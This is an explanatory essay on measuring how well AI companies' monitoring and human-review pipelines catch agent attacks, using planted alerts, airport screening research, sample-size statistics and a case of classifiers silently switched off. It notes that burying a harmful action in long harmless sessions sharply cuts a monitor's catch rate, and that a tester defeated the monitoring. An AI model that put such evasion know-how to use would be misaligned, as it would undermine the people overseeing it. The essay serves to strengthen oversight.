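Suppose a company plants 60 staged attacks in a month of ordinary traffic. The monitor flags 54, the filter passes 40 of those to reviewers, and reviewers respond correctly and in time to 27. The monitor's detection rate is 90% and the reviewers' action rate is 27 / 40, or 68%, but the system as a whole stops only 27 of the 60 attacks, or 45%. Publishing only the detection rate would overstate how well the whole system works.

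*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, criticises AI companies for publishing too little about the later stages. It asks them to report the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of staged attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. In April 2026 and again in August, Anthropic tested how many true flags survive its filter, but its April report gives no figure for how many of those flags researchers then escalate.

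### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Action rate** | True alerts that got the right response in time, divided by all true alerts | Leaves out harmful cases that never became alerts |
| **Time to acknowledgement** | From sending the alert until a named person accepts it | People can accept an alert without reading it |
| **Time to effective action** | From the harmful action until the harm can no longer grow | Looks short if the clock starts at the alert |
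| **Wrongful dismissals** | True alerts found when a second person rereads dismissed ones | Looks small as a share of all dismissals |
| **Harmful cases with no alert** | Cases that came to light through damage, staff reports or later searches | Depends on how hard anyone looked |

An incident in April 2026 shows why it matters when the measurement of response time starts. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the contractors' route had already been open for several weeks. Ninety minutes is a good response time, though it understates how long the company was exposed by a factor of hundreds.

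Unanswered alerts also distort response times. If a company calculates the median only from answered alerts, a team looks faster when it ignores difficult alerts. The company should instead report the share of all alerts answered within a fixed time, counting unanswered alerts as late.

Wrongful dismissals should be measured as a share of the true alerts that the team reads, because they can be a small share of all dismissals even when the team wrongly dismisses many of the true alerts. In the earlier example, the team dismisses about 44 alerts a week, of which 1.3 are true. Those 1.3 are 3% of dismissals but 18% of the 7.3 true alerts that the team reads. Rereading ten randomly chosen dismissals a week would find about 15 mistakes a year, enough to notice whether most involve the same type of alert.

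Harmful transcripts that trigger no alert are the hardest to count. If 20 in a million transcripts are harmful, someone who reads 1,000 at random has a 2% chance of finding at least one. Companies therefore have to rely on targeted searches, and a search is only informative if its scope is clear. After Anthropic reported three break-ins among 141,006 evaluation runs, Rep. Casar's office wrote to ask which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. These were fair questions, since Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth break-in.

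### Planted alerts at airports

A planted alert is a test case that the company inserts into the alert stream to see whether reviewers catch it. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed using it with people monitoring radar.

Airports now test screeners on a large scale with software that projects an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the item was projected. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the projected image, in case it contains a real threat.

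In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests to find out whether the scores measured skill or luck. The data came from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners.

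That is enough for a first impression, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. The standard formula for a test made *k* times longer is

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability. Starting from 0.7 at 100 tests, a score needs about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

Scores on planted images also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is the best evidence that planted cases measure something useful, but it comes from one airport. Buser and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

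If an AI company planted five alerts a week among five reviewers, each reviewer would need almost two years to see 100. With so few scores per reviewer, the company can use planted alerts to measure how well a team handles a type of alert, but it shouldn't use them to rank or discipline individual reviewers.

### When reviewers can spot the test

Planted cases often look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for the mix of images, they found that 34% either contained a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons, but the study didn't test this. Its participants had also just received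 an hour's introduction to the flaws, so they may have noticed more than they would at work.

The test images looked more realistic to screeners when the software put the weapon in a bag. Screeners found a flaw or an unlikely situation in only 8% of those images, compared with 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray. For an AI company, the equivalent of putting the weapon in a bag is hiding the harmful action inside a long, ordinary session. A test transcript that opens with an agent announcing its plan to steal passwords is unrealistic, like a gun lying on top of a purse.

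Transcript length also affects how many attacks a monitor catches. Anthropic's prompt-and-completion monitor caught 87% of the attacks in a difficult benchmark of 20 transcripts. When the company put 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) of harmless activity before each attack, the monitor caught 63%. When it added the same amount after each attack as well, the monitor caught 32%. Anthropic considers the last figure less realistic, because its live monitor reads a session many times as it grows. Even so, a company that tested only short transcripts would have greatly overestimated how many attacks its monitor catches in long ones.

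The results also hold only for attacks like the planted ones. A staff member from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Airports check their results on planted images against covert tests, and AI companies should likewise check their results on planted transcripts against attacks by someone trying to evade the monitor.

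Planting cases can also change how people search. People often miss rare targets. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked among similar shapes for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the real trials. They found more of the real Ts when the experimenters mixed in 50 extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback on them. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If all of a company's planted alerts are data leaks, its reviewers may get better at finding leaks but not sabotage.

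An action rate measured with planted alerts may not hold once the company stops planting them, so planting a few continuously is better than running an annual test.

Planted alerts take review time away from real ones. If five of the team's 50 weekly readings are planted, reviewers miss the five lowest-ranked real alerts they would otherwise have read, which contain about 0.4 true cases. They would respond correctly to roughly one fewer real case every three weeks. In exchange, the company gets 260 measurements a year of how reviewers respond to alerts.

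Some planted cases should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who escalates everything would score 100%. The system should reveal each planted case as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that nobody investigates it further. It also has to keep an accurate record of which cases are planted, because people can mistake a test for a real event, as happened when a drill in Hawaii led to a false missile warning.

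### How little five transcripts prove

In Anthropic's April test, the second-stage filter surfaced four of five planted transcripts. This result doesn't establish that the filter keeps 80% of true flags.

The exact 95% interval runs from about 28% to over 99%, and the result is reasonably compatible with any rate in that range. A filter that keeps only 28.4% of true flags would keep four or more of five transcripts 2.5% of the time. A filter that keeps 99.5% would lose at least one of five 2.5% of the time.

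The interval also assumes that the five transcripts are independent samples of the attacks that matter. People wrote all of them for the same exercise, so they probably resemble each other, and the real uncertainty is larger. The earlier result of four out of five didn't rule out a high loss rate, so it is consistent with thezvi's report that the filter lost most true positives in two of the August tests.

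Even a perfect score on a larger test leaves some doubt. A pipeline that misses 5% of attacks has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row. So a company that plants 60 cases and misses none can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, but not that it is much lower. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To show a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the company needs about 300 cases without a miss.

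Comparing two alert designs takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose reviewers act on 60% of true alerts with the old design, and the company wants to detect a rise to 80%. With the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement), the number needed for each design is about

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

or roughly 80 planted alerts per design. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 per design. Most companies can't test small changes in wording this way and should save their trials for changes that might make a big difference.

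These numbers are a problem only for the steps that involve people. Software can run 1,000 planted transcripts through the monitor and the filter overnight, and repeat the test whenever someone changes either. Anthropic skipped this check when it updated its filters, although it was probably the easiest one on the path.

### Testing a monitor that has gone quiet

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, many without screening that could have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

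The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone checking this traffic for flags would have seen none, just as if no contractor had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thought it more likely that similar gaps existed.

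A regular test would have exposed the fault. Each week, software would send a request from an ordinary contractor account that the classifier must block, then check for both the refusal and the log entry. In May 2025, the first test would have found neither. The contractors averaged a little under three million exchanges a week, so a weekly test would have limited the gap to about three million exchanges, and a daily test to about 400,000.

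The test has to take the same route as real traffic. If engineers had sent it from an internal account, they would have learned nothing about the contractors' settings. The software that checks for the log entry also has to raise an alert when the entry doesn't arrive, and it has to run separately from the monitor because the same fault can otherwise stop both.

Someone also has to know that a route exists before it can be tested. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a test schedule based on the same list of sources would have left them out. The list should come from billing or network records, which show where people are using the models.

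Counting flags would have been an easier way to detect the problem. The 1,197 transcripts average about 25 a week. Even if the normal classifiers had flagged only a tenth as many as Sonnet 5 did, a month with no flags would have been very unlikely. A monitor's owner should set a minimum expected count for each source of traffic and treat any lower count as a fault.

Public warning systems have worked this way for decades, because silence can mean either that a siren has failed or that there is nothing to warn about. French towns test their sirens at noon on the first Wednesday of the month. In the United States, the FCC requires broadcasters to send a weekly test of the Emergency Alert System's codes and a fuller test each month. If a station doesn't receive a test it was expecting, it has to find out why and log the reason. Anthropic's setup lacked this last rule, since no one was expecting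 anything to arrive.

These tests check whether the equipment works, but not whether people would take shelter. Similarly, a blocked test request shows only that the classifier and the log work, so a company still needs to plant test alerts to find out whether its reviewers act on them.

### A trial of two alert designs

A company could use a two-stage trial to find out whether reviewers judge better with the innocent explanation that the rewritten outage alert included.

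The company runs the first stage outside the live queue. It prepares 80 harmful cases and 80 harmless ones, and writes two alerts for each case, one with the explanation and one without. Eight reviewers judge 40 alerts each, half of them with the explanation, and no reviewer sees the same case twice. At ten minutes an alert, the trial takes about 53 hours of reviewers' time in total, or less than a working day each.

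Using the same cases for both designs means that neither gets an easier set. It also lets the company look at the cases where the designs led to different responses. Here is an invented result for the 80 harmful cases:

| | Acted without the explanation | Didn't act without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acted with the explanation** | 42 | 22 | 64 |
| **Didn't act with it** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| **Total** | 48 | 32 | 80 |

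The action rate rises from 60% to 80%. In 28 cases, reviewers acted with only one of the two designs, and in 22 of those it was the new one. If the designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 270 trials. The six cases where reviewers acted only with the old design are worth reading closely, because the explanation may have led reviewers to dismiss a true alert.

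Half of these alerts concern harmful behavior, far more than in real work, and the reviewers know they are in a trial. The first stage can therefore show which design is better, but not how often reviewers will act on alerts in normal work. To measure that, the company randomly assigns live alerts to the two designs. Reviewers receive about 12 true alerts a week, counting both real and planted ones, so reaching 80 per design takes about 13 weeks, provided that a second person rereads the dismissed alerts to find true ones the reviewers missed. This is also long enough to see whether the advantage fades as reviewers get used to the new format.

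The company should decide before it starts which results would change its plans:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers escalate more harmful cases, and harmless ones rise just as much | Drop the design. It makes people act more without helping them judge |
| The action rate rises, but the response still comes after the harm | Block the action first, or page someone sooner |
| Reviewers catch over 90% of planted cases but miss many attacks by a skilled tester | Replace the planted cases, which are too easy or too recognisable |
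| Neither design is clearly better after 80 cases each | Keep the shorter alert, and look for losses at another step |
| Most harmful cases never reach a reviewer | Stop work on the wording, and fix coverage or the filter |
| A known test item produces no flag | Treat the monitor as off, and search the traffic since the last successful test |
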